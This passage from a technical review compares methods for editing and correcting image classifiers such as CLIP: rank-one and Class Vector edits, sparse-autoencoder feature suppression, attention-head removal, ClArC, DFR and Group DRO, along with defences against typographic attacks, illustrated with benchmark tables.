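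They then edited one layer of a ResNet-50 version of CLIP so that the word "iPod" produced the same output as a blank area. The edit needed only one example pair, which could use a photograph of a teapot with the note or even an ImageNet picture of a can opener with typed text pasted on it. Both versions corrected all the errors without substantially lowering accuracy on clean images.

Fine-tuning one layer corrected only some of the errors. Fine-tuning the later layers as well corrected most of them, but the model then began to associate the word "iPod" with "teapot", the class of the training example. It also became worse at recognising real iPods. Training on labels could plausibly cause this, because a model can classify a labelled teapot correctly by learning that the word "iPod" means teapot. The edit didn't use a label, so there was no class for the model to associate with the word.

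The test was very small, with six objects and one word. The edit targeted only "iPod", and the experiment provides no evidence that it would protect against a note with a different word.

### Editing and fine-tuning at a larger scale

To test more concepts, the researchers generated altered images automatically. Segmentation models, which outline the objects in a picture, located concepts such as "road" or "wheel" in images from ImageNet and Places, a collection of scene photographs. A style-transfer program then gave each concept a new texture, such as wood, gravel, graffiti or snow. For each combination of concept and texture, the edit used a few pairs of original and altered images from a single class. The researchers tested it on images from that class and from other classes that contain the same concept.

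The measure is the share of new errors that an edit removes:

errors corrected = (errors before − errors after) / errors before

The score counts only images that the model classified correctly before the alteration. If wooden wheels cause 100 errors and 70 remain after the edit, the score is 30%. If 120 remain, the score is −20%.

With only three pairs, editing often removed more than 20 percentage points of the errors in classes it had not used. It also worked on new textures, such as a different kind of wood. Fine-tuning did well on the class it was trained on, but in other classes it typically caused more errors than it fixed. Extra examples from the same class often made this worse.

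This is the best evidence that an edit can change how a model treats a concept everywhere, not only in one class. Some of the conditions favoured editing, however. An engineer fine-tuning a real model would normally collect examples from several classes. Each edit used only a few pairs, but the researchers chose its layer and other settings by checking results on 30% of the altered images, including images from other classes. They chose the settings for fine-tuning the same way, but an engineer with just three pictures would not have those extra images to check. For the snow and iPod tests, the researchers reused settings that had worked well here.

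The test also left out cases like the car's. Santurkar and colleagues removed combinations in which the altered concept overlapped heavily with the object to be recognised, because altering it might destroy the evidence for the class. One of their examples is the concept "person" in clothing classes such as "suit". A long robe covers most of the person wearing it, so results for roads and wheels may not carry over to pedestrians' clothes.

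### Subtracting snow from a representation

Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, returned to the snow and iPod problems with a different kind of edit. They define the Class Vector of a class c as the change that training made to its mean representation:

κ(c) = mean of f_trained(x) − mean of f_start(x), over images x of class c

Here f_trained is the part of the trained network before its head, and f_start is the same part before training. To isolate snow, they subtract one Class Vector from another:

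u = κ(bus in snow) − κ(bus)

The vector u is the difference between the trained network's mean representations of snowy and ordinary buses, minus the same difference in the untrained network. The first difference is the difference-of-means concept direction from the first section. Subtracting the second removes whatever separated the two groups of pictures before training.

The edit then replaces a representation h with h − u. Unlike the projection used for concept deletion, it subtracts the same amount for every image it changes, however much snow the image shows. Kim and Do applied it in two ways. The first, steering, changes the representation while the model runs, but only if the representation is similar enough to the class's mean. The second makes the edit permanent by training part of the network's last block until images of the class produce the shifted representation.

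They tested three CLIP image encoders on the snow photographs of Santurkar and colleagues, by their count 140 images in seven classes. The encoders are vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches and process them together. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent ± the standard deviation across classes.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 55.2 ± 24.6 | 53.4 ± 29.9 | 60.2 ± 22.5 |
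| Random vector of equal length | 26.2 ± 23.0 | 16.2 ± 22.7 | 49.7 ± 26.1 |
| Retraining | 55.8 ± 48.4 | 55.8 ± 48.5 | 75.3 ± 15.5 |
| Direct matching | 72.0 ± 22.8 | 73.9 ± 23.5 | 74.6 ± 16.4 |
| Class Vector, steering | 69.7 ± 2.6 | 72.2 ± 3.8 | 71.3 ± 3.2 |
| Class Vector, weight change | 72.7 ± 21.4 | 76.2 ± 21.2 | 78.3 ± 16.9 |

Direct matching, which Kim and Do credit to the 2021 study, trains the network to give each snowy image the representation of its target class. On ViT-B/16 it reached 72.0%, against 72.7% for the Class Vector weight change. Only about a hundred photographs remained for testing, so this gap is less than one photograph and the ranking of the better methods is uncertain. The gain over the unedited model is large, though, and a random vector of the same length made the results much worse, so the direction of the edit clearly matters.

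The spreads should also be interpreted with caution. A standard deviation of 21 points means some classes still did badly after the edit. Steering had a spread of only 2.6 to 3.8 points, which is surprisingly small because each class had only 20 images, so one image changes a class's score by five points.

Retraining did poorly here partly because it had so few images. When Kim and Do gave each method more images, retraining caught up at about 35% of the available data, or seven photographs per class in the snow test. An engineer who can collect that many may not need a special editing method.

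The typographic test used six classes of objects with the word "iPod". The edit subtracted the difference between the Class Vectors for objects with and without text.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, clean images | 75.0 ± 38.2 | 100 ± 0.0 | 100 ± 0.0 |
| No edit, attacked images | 48.9 ± 38.2 | 76.7 ± 33.1 | 38.9 ± 19.4 |
| Retraining | 80.0 ± 34.2 | 66.7 ± 47.1 | 98.8 ± 2.5 |
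| Direct matching | 97.7 ± 3.1 | 91.1 ± 8.3 | 87.8 ± 13.0 |
| Class Vector, steering | 88.9 ± 22.0 | 98.9 ± 2.5 | 93.3 ± 7.7 |
| Class Vector, weight change | 98.9 ± 2.5 | 99.0 ± 2.5 | 93.3 ± 6.7 |

The Class Vector edits repaired most of the damage, although plain retraining did better on the largest encoder. On ViT-B/16, the weight change gave higher accuracy on attacked images than the unedited model had on clean ones, so it probably did more than cancel the word's effect. Its training pulls images toward the mean of their correct class, which would help with any error in those classes.

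The whole set had only 90 images, most of which Kim and Do made by pasting typed text onto a few photographs and by rotating, cropping and recolouring them. Some test images may therefore closely resemble the images used for the edit, which would make the results look better than they would be on new objects.

### Letting a network choose the weights

The edits for snow and "iPod" require someone to name the concept. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from a single misclassified image and its correct label. A second network takes the image as input and selects a small set of weights, and ordinary fine-tuning then changes only those. To train the second network, the researchers pasted patches from unrelated pictures into photographs and had it select weights whose adjustment would restore the original prediction.

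The benchmark contains 2,354 photographs from 16 groups of similar errors, such as volleyballs that the model took for basketballs, and 1,952 generated images in unusual styles or lighting. Most of the methods tested could correct the one image they were given almost every time. Correcting similar images too, without changing predictions on unrelated ones, was much harder. The learned selection balanced these two goals best. A rank-one method designed for language models showed little promise on these vision transformers, so the success of rank-one edits in older convolutional networks may not carry over to every design.

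This convenience leaves the engineer with less control over which concept the edit changes. If the engineer supplies a photograph of a pedestrian in a robe whom the car failed to detect, the edit might change how the car's classifier responds to robes, to that street or to the light that day. Only tests on other images would show which.

### Language models as editors

By late 2026, language models could edit classifiers. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) gave five language models tools to inspect a classifier and change its weights directly. Each task included five or eight support images, with the labels the classifier should give them after the edit, and 64 reference images whose predictions should stay the same. The language model received the classifier's responses to the images, but not the images themselves. It could not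 use gradients, the slopes that guide ordinary training, and was limited to 20 test runs, 30 readings of the weights and eight edits.

The researchers scored each edit on new images. The net score is the share of target images the edit changed as requested, minus the share of other predictions it spoiled.

They also asked whether a classifier can be easier to edit if its makers prepare it in advance. Their edit-ready training rehearses simple edits while the classifier is still learning. Each rehearsal finds the features d that distinguish the support images from the reference images and temporarily changes the last layer:

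W' = W + β(e_t − e_y)dᵀ

Here t is the new class, y is the old class, and e_t and e_y pick out their rows of weights. For an image with representation a, the change raises the score of t by β(d·a) and lowers the score of y by the same amount. This too is a rank-one edit. Training discards this temporary change but adjusts the whole network so that such edits work on new images of the concept without changing other predictions.

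The table gives net scores for the two strongest editors on five of the nine settings, and the mean over all nine.

| Task and classifier | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, edit-ready | Claude Opus 5.5, standard | Claude Opus 5.5, edit-ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel a bird species, ResNet-18 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Relabel a bird species, ViT-B/16 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
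| Fix a confusion of two classes, ResNet-50 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Fix misread sketches, ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Fix misread sketches, ViT-B/16 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Mean of nine settings | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Preparing classifiers for editing helped most where standard classifiers were hard to edit. The choice of preparation method may matter less. An older method that simulates gradient steps had means of 0.71 and 0.68, and its difference from edit-ready training was not statistically significant. Each setting had eight or nine editing requests, so only large differences are reliable.

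The bird tasks use Waterbirds, a dataset better known as a test of whether classifiers rely on the background. Ropinski and Kranz instead used the editor to move one species to the other class, so the rise from 0.33 to 0.76 does not measure whether the classifier depends on the land or water behind the bird.

The sketches are closer to the car's problem, because the classifier has learned a class but misclassifies an unfamiliar kind of picture of it. On standard classifiers, Claude Opus 5.5 corrected 78% of these errors with ResNet-18 and 88% with ViT-B/16. It also turned 6% to 7% of the other, previously correct predictions into errors. Edit-ready training made no clear difference on this task.

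After editing, accuracy on the full test sets was three to four points lower on average for every training method. Santurkar and colleagues accepted only settings that lowered accuracy by at most 0.25 points in their large synthetic test. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but losing three points to make one repair would be hard to accept in a car's vision system.

Nearly all the edits changed the last layer (291 of 292 by GPT-6 Astra and 296 of 308 by Claude Opus 5.5). Such an edit changes how existing features determine the class, but not the features themselves. It can therefore help the classifier recognize a pedestrian in a robe only if some feature already separates robes from other pale shapes.

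### Finding faults, evading edits and planting new faults

In all these experiments, someone had already found the fault, or at least an image that the model got wrong. Santurkar and colleagues also used their altered images to search for faults. When they changed the texture of grass, VGG16's accuracy on croquet balls fell by 25%, while its accuracy on collies stayed the same. They also found that the class "groom" depended on a dress being present. A similar search could reveal that the car relies on coats before it goes abroad. But the search covers only concepts that a segmentation model can outline and textures that someone thought to try, so it would miss the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in ordinary photographs.

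None of the four studies gave an attacker a chance to respond to the edit. They tested only whether it repaired the attack the engineer had in mind, and an attacker who knew about the repair would choose another. The rank-one edit changes the output for a key k in proportion to dᵀC⁻¹k, so an attacker could largely escape it by using a different word, or the same word in different lettering, that makes this number small. The studies did not test how hard that would be.

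The same tools can also plant faults. Santurkar and colleagues warn that direct control over a model's rules could make it easier for an adversary to introduce weaknesses, for example by changing the model's behaviour toward one demographic group. The bird experiments come close to demonstrating this, because moving a species to the wrong class plants an error. With five support images, Claude Opus 5.5 moved 39% of the test images of a species in a standard ViT-B/16 and 85% in an edit-ready one. Preparing a classifier for repairs could therefore also make it easier to sabotage.

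Overall accuracy would be a poor safeguard. If one pedestrian in 500 wears a robe, an edit that makes the car miss everyone in a robe lowers its accuracy by at most 0.2 points, less than the 0.25-point drop allowed in the large synthetic test.

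## Benchmark tests of switching off a misleading concept

Many of the editing experiments used too few photographs to give precise results. Two larger benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA, make it easier to see whether switching off a misleading concept improves accuracy on the images where that concept causes errors. Both label each image for its class and for the misleading concept, so researchers can compute worst-group accuracy. *SAGE* (2026) lists both among its standard benchmarks.

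### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds in 2019 by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds. Each image shows a waterbird or a landbird on a water or land background, which gives four groups. In the standard training set, 95% of the birds have the matching background. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on new pictures with the same mix, but it would misclassify every landbird on water and every waterbird on land.

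The correlation in CelebA arose naturally. The dataset has 202,599 photographs of celebrity faces with 40 yes-or-no labels each, and the usual task is to recognise blond hair. Few of the blond people are men, so a classifier can use gender as a shortcut. Delzer and Bender strengthened this link in a sample of 1,000 images, so that 98% of the blond people were women and 98% of the rest were men. Their classifier scored 92% on validation images with the same mix, but only 38.2% on the group it did worst on in a separate test set.

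A test of concept suppression needs a model that relies on the misleading concept, and some newer models may not. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) tested three image encoders, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, on Waterbirds. None seemed to have learned the background shortcut, so the researchers dropped the measure as uninformative.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

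To find a concept activation vector, someone has to choose a concept and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled images, and people work out afterwards what each one stands for. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the basic version. For a representation h, it computes

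z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z holds the strength of each feature, and each column of W₂ is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature strengths and multiplies the sum by λ, which favours explanations with few features. If part of a representation is a vector of length 2, one feature pointing in the same direction gives a penalty of 2λ, while four perpendicular features of strength 1 that add up to the same vector give 4λ. Another common version, called top-k, keeps only the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

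To switch off feature j during a forward pass, an engineer sets its strength to zero and passes the result to the next layer. If the engineer also keeps the part of h that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, the edit is

h' = h − zⱼnⱼ

where nⱼ is the feature's direction. The projection from the theory section removes everything along a direction in every image. This edit removes only the amount the autoencoder attributes to the feature, which is zero when the feature is inactive. An ideal coat feature would therefore leave a pedestrian in a robe untouched, even if the directions for coats and bodies overlapped.

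### Which features can steer CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32 in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. The model represents each image patch with 768 numbers per layer, and each autoencoder has 49,152 features.

They first measured how precisely a feature can change CLIP's output. They set the feature to a high strength on all patches and compared the model's probabilities for 5,000 words before (p) and after (p̃). The steerability score is

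S = Σ (p̃ − p)², summed over the words and averaged over images

A feature that moves nearly all the probability to one word scores about 1. One that spreads it evenly over ten words scores about 0.1, which was the threshold for calling a feature steerable. In a sample of 12,000 features from the last layer, 1,322 (11%) passed. About 100 of them sent practically all the probability to a single word; one such feature always produced "dragon".

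In another comparison, a quarter of the last layer's features reached about 550 words (11% of the vocabulary), while a quarter of its neurons, the individual activations, reached about 50 words (1%). But the dictionary has 64 times as many features as the layer has neurons, so this compared about 12,300 features with 192 neurons, and each neuron reached more words on average. Joseph and colleagues also found that similar shares of features and neurons were steerable. The dictionary's advantage is the number of different controls it offers.

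Steerability measures the effect of turning a feature up, but removing a misleading concept requires turning features down. A feature that can make CLIP answer "dragon" may not be the only one the model uses to recognise dragons, so turning it down may not remove the concept.

### Switching off backgrounds and hair colour

For the benchmark tests, Joseph and colleagues split the training images by whether they contained the misleading concept. They then selected every feature j whose average strength was higher by at least τ in the images with the concept:

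mean of zⱼ with the concept > mean of zⱼ without it + τ

A higher τ selects fewer features. Two rules were used to choose τ for each layer on validation images. The strict rule maximized overall and worst-group accuracy together. The relaxed rule prioritized worst-group accuracy and allowed an accuracy loss of up to 4% in the other groups.

In the CelebA task, CLIP had to recognise gender and blond hair was the misleading concept, which reverses the usual setup. The table gives percentage accuracy for the layer and autoencoder with the best worst-group result.

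| Edit | CelebA, overall | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, overall | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 22.4 |
| Features off, strict rule | 93.6 | 81.1 | 69.0 | 24.6 |
| Features off, relaxed rule | 94.7 | 86.7 | 70.1 | 36.6 |
| Neurons off, relaxed rule | 93.5 | 80.6 | 68.8 | 22.4 |
| Random features off, relaxed rule | 92.8 | 78.9 | 68.8 | 22.6 |

The gains under the strict rule are small. The CelebA figures move in steps of 0.56 points, which implies about 180 images in the worst group, so a gain of 3.3 points means six more faces classified correctly. The same reasoning gives about 640 images for Waterbirds and a gain of 14 birds. The relaxed rule did much better, with about 91 more birds classified correctly, but CLIP still misclassified almost two thirds of the worst group.

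Picking the best layer and autoencoder after seeing the test results may also make the method look better than it is. There were 58 combinations to choose from on CelebA and 36 on Waterbirds. Random edits tried on just as many combinations barely changed the results, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the larger gains. But an engineer would have to choose the layer in advance, and the best one differed between tasks and rules. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse concepts such as backgrounds separate more easily in early layers, and local ones such as hair in later layers.

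They also used the method against typographic attacks. To find features for written words, they compared ordinary photographs with copies that had a misleading word added, then included other features with similar directions. This gave 495 features, about 1% of the last layer's dictionary. The main competing method, Defense-Prefix, doesn't change the image encoder and instead puts a learned token before each class name. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three sets of attacked photographs.

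| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| Features off | 72 | 67 | 79 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

Switching off the features lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 0.7 points. The method did roughly as well as a defence trained for this purpose, and on one dataset the two together did better than either alone. The method may work better on written words than on backgrounds because the researchers could add a word to a photograph and leave everything else unchanged, which gave them a cleaner comparison for choosing features than two sets of photographs of different birds.

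### Removing attention heads

A vision transformer also has built-in parts, called attention heads, that an engineer can remove without training a dictionary. Each layer contains several heads, which gather information from different patches of the image. Because layers add their outputs together, CLIP's final representation is a sum that includes a direct contribution from each head. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) found that most of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers.

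To describe a head, they used CLIP's text encoder to turn 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT into vectors. Their procedure picks the sentence whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output, subtracts that direction and repeats the search. For some heads, the descriptions were consistent. One head's top sentences all named places, such as the Arizona desert and Rio de Janeiro, while another's were about letters of the alphabet.

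The researchers read the descriptions, marked the heads that dealt with locations, and replaced each one's direct contribution with its average over many images. These contributions are then the same for every image, so they no longer help distinguish a lake from a forest. For comparison, the researchers also removed ten heads at random and kept the best of five attempts. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in per cent.

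| Edit | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Random heads removed | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Location heads removed | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

The gain of 25 points on ViT-L/14 is far larger than any gain Joseph and colleagues achieved on Waterbirds, although they used a different CLIP model with a much lower starting score. But removing random heads also produced a gain of ten points. This may be because any large removal shifts the balance between the two class scores, which can help the worst group without making the model ignore the background. On ViT-H/14, the largest model, the gain was only six points.

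Gandelsman and colleagues also found that many heads had no single clear role, so removing one could remove useful information too. They removed only the heads' direct contributions, so background information that had already passed to other parts of the network remained.

### Correcting a model along a concept vector

The ClArC (class artifact compensation) methods use a concept activation vector to correct an already trained classifier. Anders and colleagues introduced the approach in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019). One of their examples was ImageNet's "jigsaw puzzle" class, where a pattern laid over many of the images was often all that defined the class.

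The projective version, P-ClArC, replaces the component along the concept vector v with its average value in images without the concept. If z₀ is the mean representation of those images,

h' = h − (v·h)v + (v·z₀)v

This is the earlier projection plus a constant. It works best when the misleading mark appears in only one class and the model already handles unmarked images well. It would not help the hypothetical car, whose average clothing value for people without coats is 0. The constant adds nothing, so the car would miss every pedestrian, as it did when the engineer deleted clothing.

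Augmentative ClArC sets the concept's value in every image to the average for images *with* the concept. The car's score would become body + 0.5, and it would detect people everywhere until the engineer retrained the later layers. Because the clothing value would be constant, the retrained layers could not rely on it.

A later version by Dreyer and colleagues, called RR-ClArC, leaves the representation alone and retrains the model with a penalty for responding to the concept:

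L = classification loss + λ(∇ₕ[m·g(h)]·v)²

Here g(h) is the list of class scores and m holds a weight for each class. The bracket measures how quickly the weighted scores change along v, much like the sensitivity test of Kim and colleagues. Unlike with P-ClArC, an engineer can exempt a class from the correction by setting its weight to zero, for example to stop "wolf" from depending on snow while leaving "ski" unchanged.

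### Rivals that name no concept

Two widely used competing methods use group labels instead of locating a concept inside the network. One of them, deep feature reweighting (DFR), retrains only the last layer of a trained classifier, using equally many images from each group. The reasoning, which *HSFM* (2026) also follows, is that a model that fails on rare groups often still has useful features, but its last layer combines them badly.

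Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) changes the goal of training. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of the worst group:

minimise over the weights: max over groups g of (average loss in g)

In practice, training uses all groups at every step but gives more weight to those with high losses. A large network can memorise a few rare images, so the method also needs strong regularisation, which penalises the network for fitting individual examples too closely.

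*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists high worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds for both rivals, 92.3% for DFR and 91.6% for Group DRO. These come from ResNet-50 models trained on the task, while the head and feature edits changed a CLIP model that had never trained on Waterbirds. The comparison is uneven, but the choice of model alone is unlikely to explain why the best head removal scores about 20 points lower.

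Delzer and Bender compared the approaches on the same classifiers, with very little data. In most tasks, each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. They also tested counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters an image just enough to flip the model's answer. A judge then decides whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label.

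The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. In the smiling task, the misleading feature was the opacity of an added watermark. The last row is the mean over all nine tasks, which include medical images and simple drawings.

| Task | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, two rare groups | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
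| Blond hair, one rare group | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 66.1 | 67.9 |
| Smiling, two rare groups | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Smiling, one rare group | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | 14.3 | 65.4 | 84.4 |
| Mean of nine tasks | 22.3 | 35.8 | 48.4 | 47.9 | 60.5 | 63.4 |

With so few images, concept vectors had an advantage over DFR. But to keep the comparison equal, Delzer and Bender made DFR reuse training images, which put it at a disadvantage. The classifier already labelled most of those images correctly, so DFR could learn little from them. On a medical dataset with 93 training images in the smallest group, DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy of any method, 70.8%. The counterfactual method benefited indirectly from balanced data, because its judge was a model trained on such data, used in place of a human expert.

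As a rough rule, this suggests that a concept vector may be the better choice for the car if the engineer has eight photographs of pedestrians in robes. An engineer with several hundred should probably try retraining the last layer first.

DFR cannot work when a group has no examples. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a method that avoids this problem by training a model's representation to ignore backgrounds before the model learns the bird classes. Its worst-group accuracy stayed above 90% even when every training bird had the matching background.

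### How many labels each method needs

The methods differ a lot in the labels they need.

| Method | Labels for making the correction | How researchers chose the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Removing heads | None; a person reads the descriptions | By hand |
| Switching off features | Concept label on training images | Group accuracy on validation images; best layer picked from test results |
| P-ClArC and RR-ClArC | Class and concept labels on a representative sample | Group accuracy on validation images |
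| DFR | Group label on every image in the balanced set | Group accuracy on validation images |
| Group DRO | Group label on every training image | Group accuracy on validation images |
| Counterfactuals | A verdict on each altered image | Share of alterations that the judge accepts as real changes of class |

Published tables can hide these differences. They often list DFR as needing no group labels for training, because it takes its balanced set from the validation images. *SAGE* marks such methods with a double tick to show that they also train on validation labels.

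Only Joseph and colleagues appear to have tuned any part of their correction on test images, when they chose the layer. But most of these studies chose settings on validation images sorted into the same four groups as the test images, so the researchers knew which concept would matter. Similarly, an engineer who tuned the car on coats and robes would learn little about how it responds to umbrellas.

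Delzer and Bender also tried to do without true labels by grouping images according to which pixels had influenced the classifier and using the clusters as labels. For gender in the blond-hair task, they found no usable clusters. In the smiling task, only 20% of the images assigned to one rare group belonged there, and RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy fell from 32.6% to 12.6%. Group DRO's rose from 4.8% to 40.8% with the same poor labels. Label quality is an unlikely explanation for that rise, which probably reflects the tiny validation groups.

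### Do the features match concepts?

The main objection to using sparse autoencoders for control is that their features may not correspond to the concepts an engineer wants to remove. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, describe three ways this can go wrong, and each would cause a different problem for the car:

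- Splitting: several features share one concept. If "coat" is split into buttons, collars and dark cloth, switching off one leaves the others.
- Absorption: a general feature stays silent where a more specific one takes over. Switching off "coat" might then leave raincoats.
- Composition: one feature stands for concepts that usually occur together, like the single direction for "person in a coat" in the theory section.

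The researchers tested dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features on CLIP and DINOv2. They measured how closely each feature's activity matched human labels for details such as the pattern on a bird's breast. Combinations of up to three features matched the labels better than single features did, as expected if a concept is split across several features. Even so, every type of autoencoder did much worse than a linear classifier trained on the labels, which shows that the features captured only part of the information in the models' representations.

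A feature can also match a label by accident, for example by responding to the water around a duck. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one detail, then tested whether the matching features switched on or off as they should. For top-k autoencoders trained on bird images, larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but as the dictionaries grew, their response to the edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend moderate sizes. Joseph and colleagues used a dictionary 12 times as large as the largest one in this test, but they used it on patches inside the network, so the finding may not apply directly to their work.

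In *Prisma*, a set of tools for studying vision models, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) report that their CLIP autoencoders needed about 500 active features to describe each image patch well, compared with 12 to 74 per token (a word or part of one) in a small language model. When they allowed only 64 or 128 per patch, some features still mixed several concepts.

Defenders can reply that suppression doesn't need a complete or perfectly clean dictionary. Joseph and colleagues switched off whole sets of features, which partly deals with splitting, and their edits beat the same procedure applied to neurons. This is good evidence that the features are more useful than neurons, but the study didn't compare them with a concept vector fitted to the same labels.

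Olson and colleagues argue more broadly for the features by training classifiers on them and testing the classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of images. With DINOv2, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 61.8% on a set of difficult photographs but fell from 75.2% to 66.3% on artistic pictures. Results for CLIP were also mixed, and a ResNet did worse on every set.

Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, accept part of the objection. When they replaced CLIP's representations with an autoencoder's reconstructions, accuracy usually fell, in one case by 26 points. A feature that matters for reconstructing a representation may matter little for the task. They therefore keep the original representation and add a push along the features active in that image:

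h' = h + α(ĥ − b)

Here ĥ is the reconstruction, b is close to the average representation, and α sets the size of the shift. The shift raised accuracy by up to 4.1 points without any labels. But since ĥ is close to h, the formula mostly moves each image's representation away from the average, and this doesn't depend much on what the individual features mean.

When the true labels of similar images guided the choice of features, the gain reached 21.4 points. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the useful features exist but are difficult to select. However, most of the improvement probably came from the labels, because steering CLIP's ordinary representation with similar labelled images gave a gain of 20.2 points in the same test and did better than the sparse features on another dataset.

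## Tests against words written on objects

Joseph and colleagues had more success switching off written words than backgrounds, and other researchers have tried to find which parts of CLIP recognise written words. Nobody deliberately trained CLIP to do this. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) suggest in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* that it came to confuse words with objects because products, signs and labels often appear next to the things they name. If a tin is labelled "peas" and its caption mentions peas, recognising the lettering helps CLIP match the image to the caption.

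Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that some neurons in CLIP respond to the same concept in different forms. OpenAI's announcement of the work describes one that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and by triggering it the researchers made CLIP label a dog a piggy bank. They called such tricks typographic attacks. The object and the writing both contribute to CLIP's image vector, and if the writing contributes more, the vector ends up closer to the text vector for the wrong class.

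Materzyńska and colleagues then asked whether they could separate the two contributions. CLIP picked the right typed string out of 20,000 for 62% of pictures of nonsense words, so its ability to spell did not depend entirely on knowing what a word means. They trained a projection that keeps 256 of the 512 dimensions of CLIP's vectors and discards as much spelling information as possible. The projection raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 photographs of objects with misleading notes, but lowered it from 56.7% to 50.4% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so it also removed useful information about objects.

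For a larger test, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026), in *SCAM*, took 1,162 photographs of objects beside sticky notes with handwritten words such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn". Each model had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. Across 99 models that match images with text, the notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 version of CLIP fell from 99.1% to 40.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

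### Finding the heads that carry text

CLIP's vision transformer keeps one list of numbers for each image patch and an extra one called the class token. Attention heads copy information from the patches into the class token, which becomes the image vector after the last layer. A written word can therefore affect the answer only through information that attention heads copy.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to recover either the object or an added word from the class token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually. The word was hard to recover in the first half of the network, but accuracy then rose quickly to more than 99% at the end.

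To find the heads responsible, the researchers added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head a score:

T = Σ over images of (attention to text patches ÷ attention to all patches)

The procedure tests attention heads in order of score, starting with the highest. It disables a head, by setting its contribution to the class token to zero, if doing so raises accuracy on attacked images. It stops when accuracy on clean images would fall by a full percentage point or when ten heads in a row have not helped. It disabled 8 of 144 heads in the smallest of five CLIP models and 29 of 288 in ViT-L, which lost the largest share of its heads.

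On three sets of photographs with real notes, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points. On most ordinary photographs it stayed within one point of the original, and the largest drop was 1.7 points. In a CLIP model that classifies skin lesions, added text lowered accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and disabling the heads raised it to 81.4%.

The edited models became much worse at reading. When Hufe and colleagues showed the models a picture of a word and had them pick that word from a short list, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% and the largest model's from 74.8% to 54.5%.

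A simpler defence uses a text detector to find and blur the words in each image, leaving CLIP unchanged. On ImageNet photographs with added words, blurring beat Dyslexify in all five models, by 1.7 to 10.8 points, and it barely affected accuracy on clean images. Unlike Dyslexify, it requires running the detector on every image. Still, this result is a good reason to try blurring first for someone who only wants to stop written notes from fooling a classifier.

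### One dictionary for each head

A head can attend to a patch with text on it without passing the word on. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, therefore examined what each head outputs. They trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder in which every head has its own dictionary. For head i with output xᵢ, the strengths of its features are

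zᵢ = σ(Wᵢxᵢ + bᵢ)

where σ is the top-k rule, which here keeps 128 features across the whole layer. A shared decoder then uses the features of all the heads to predict o, the attention layer's combined output:

ô = W[z₁, …, zₕ] + b

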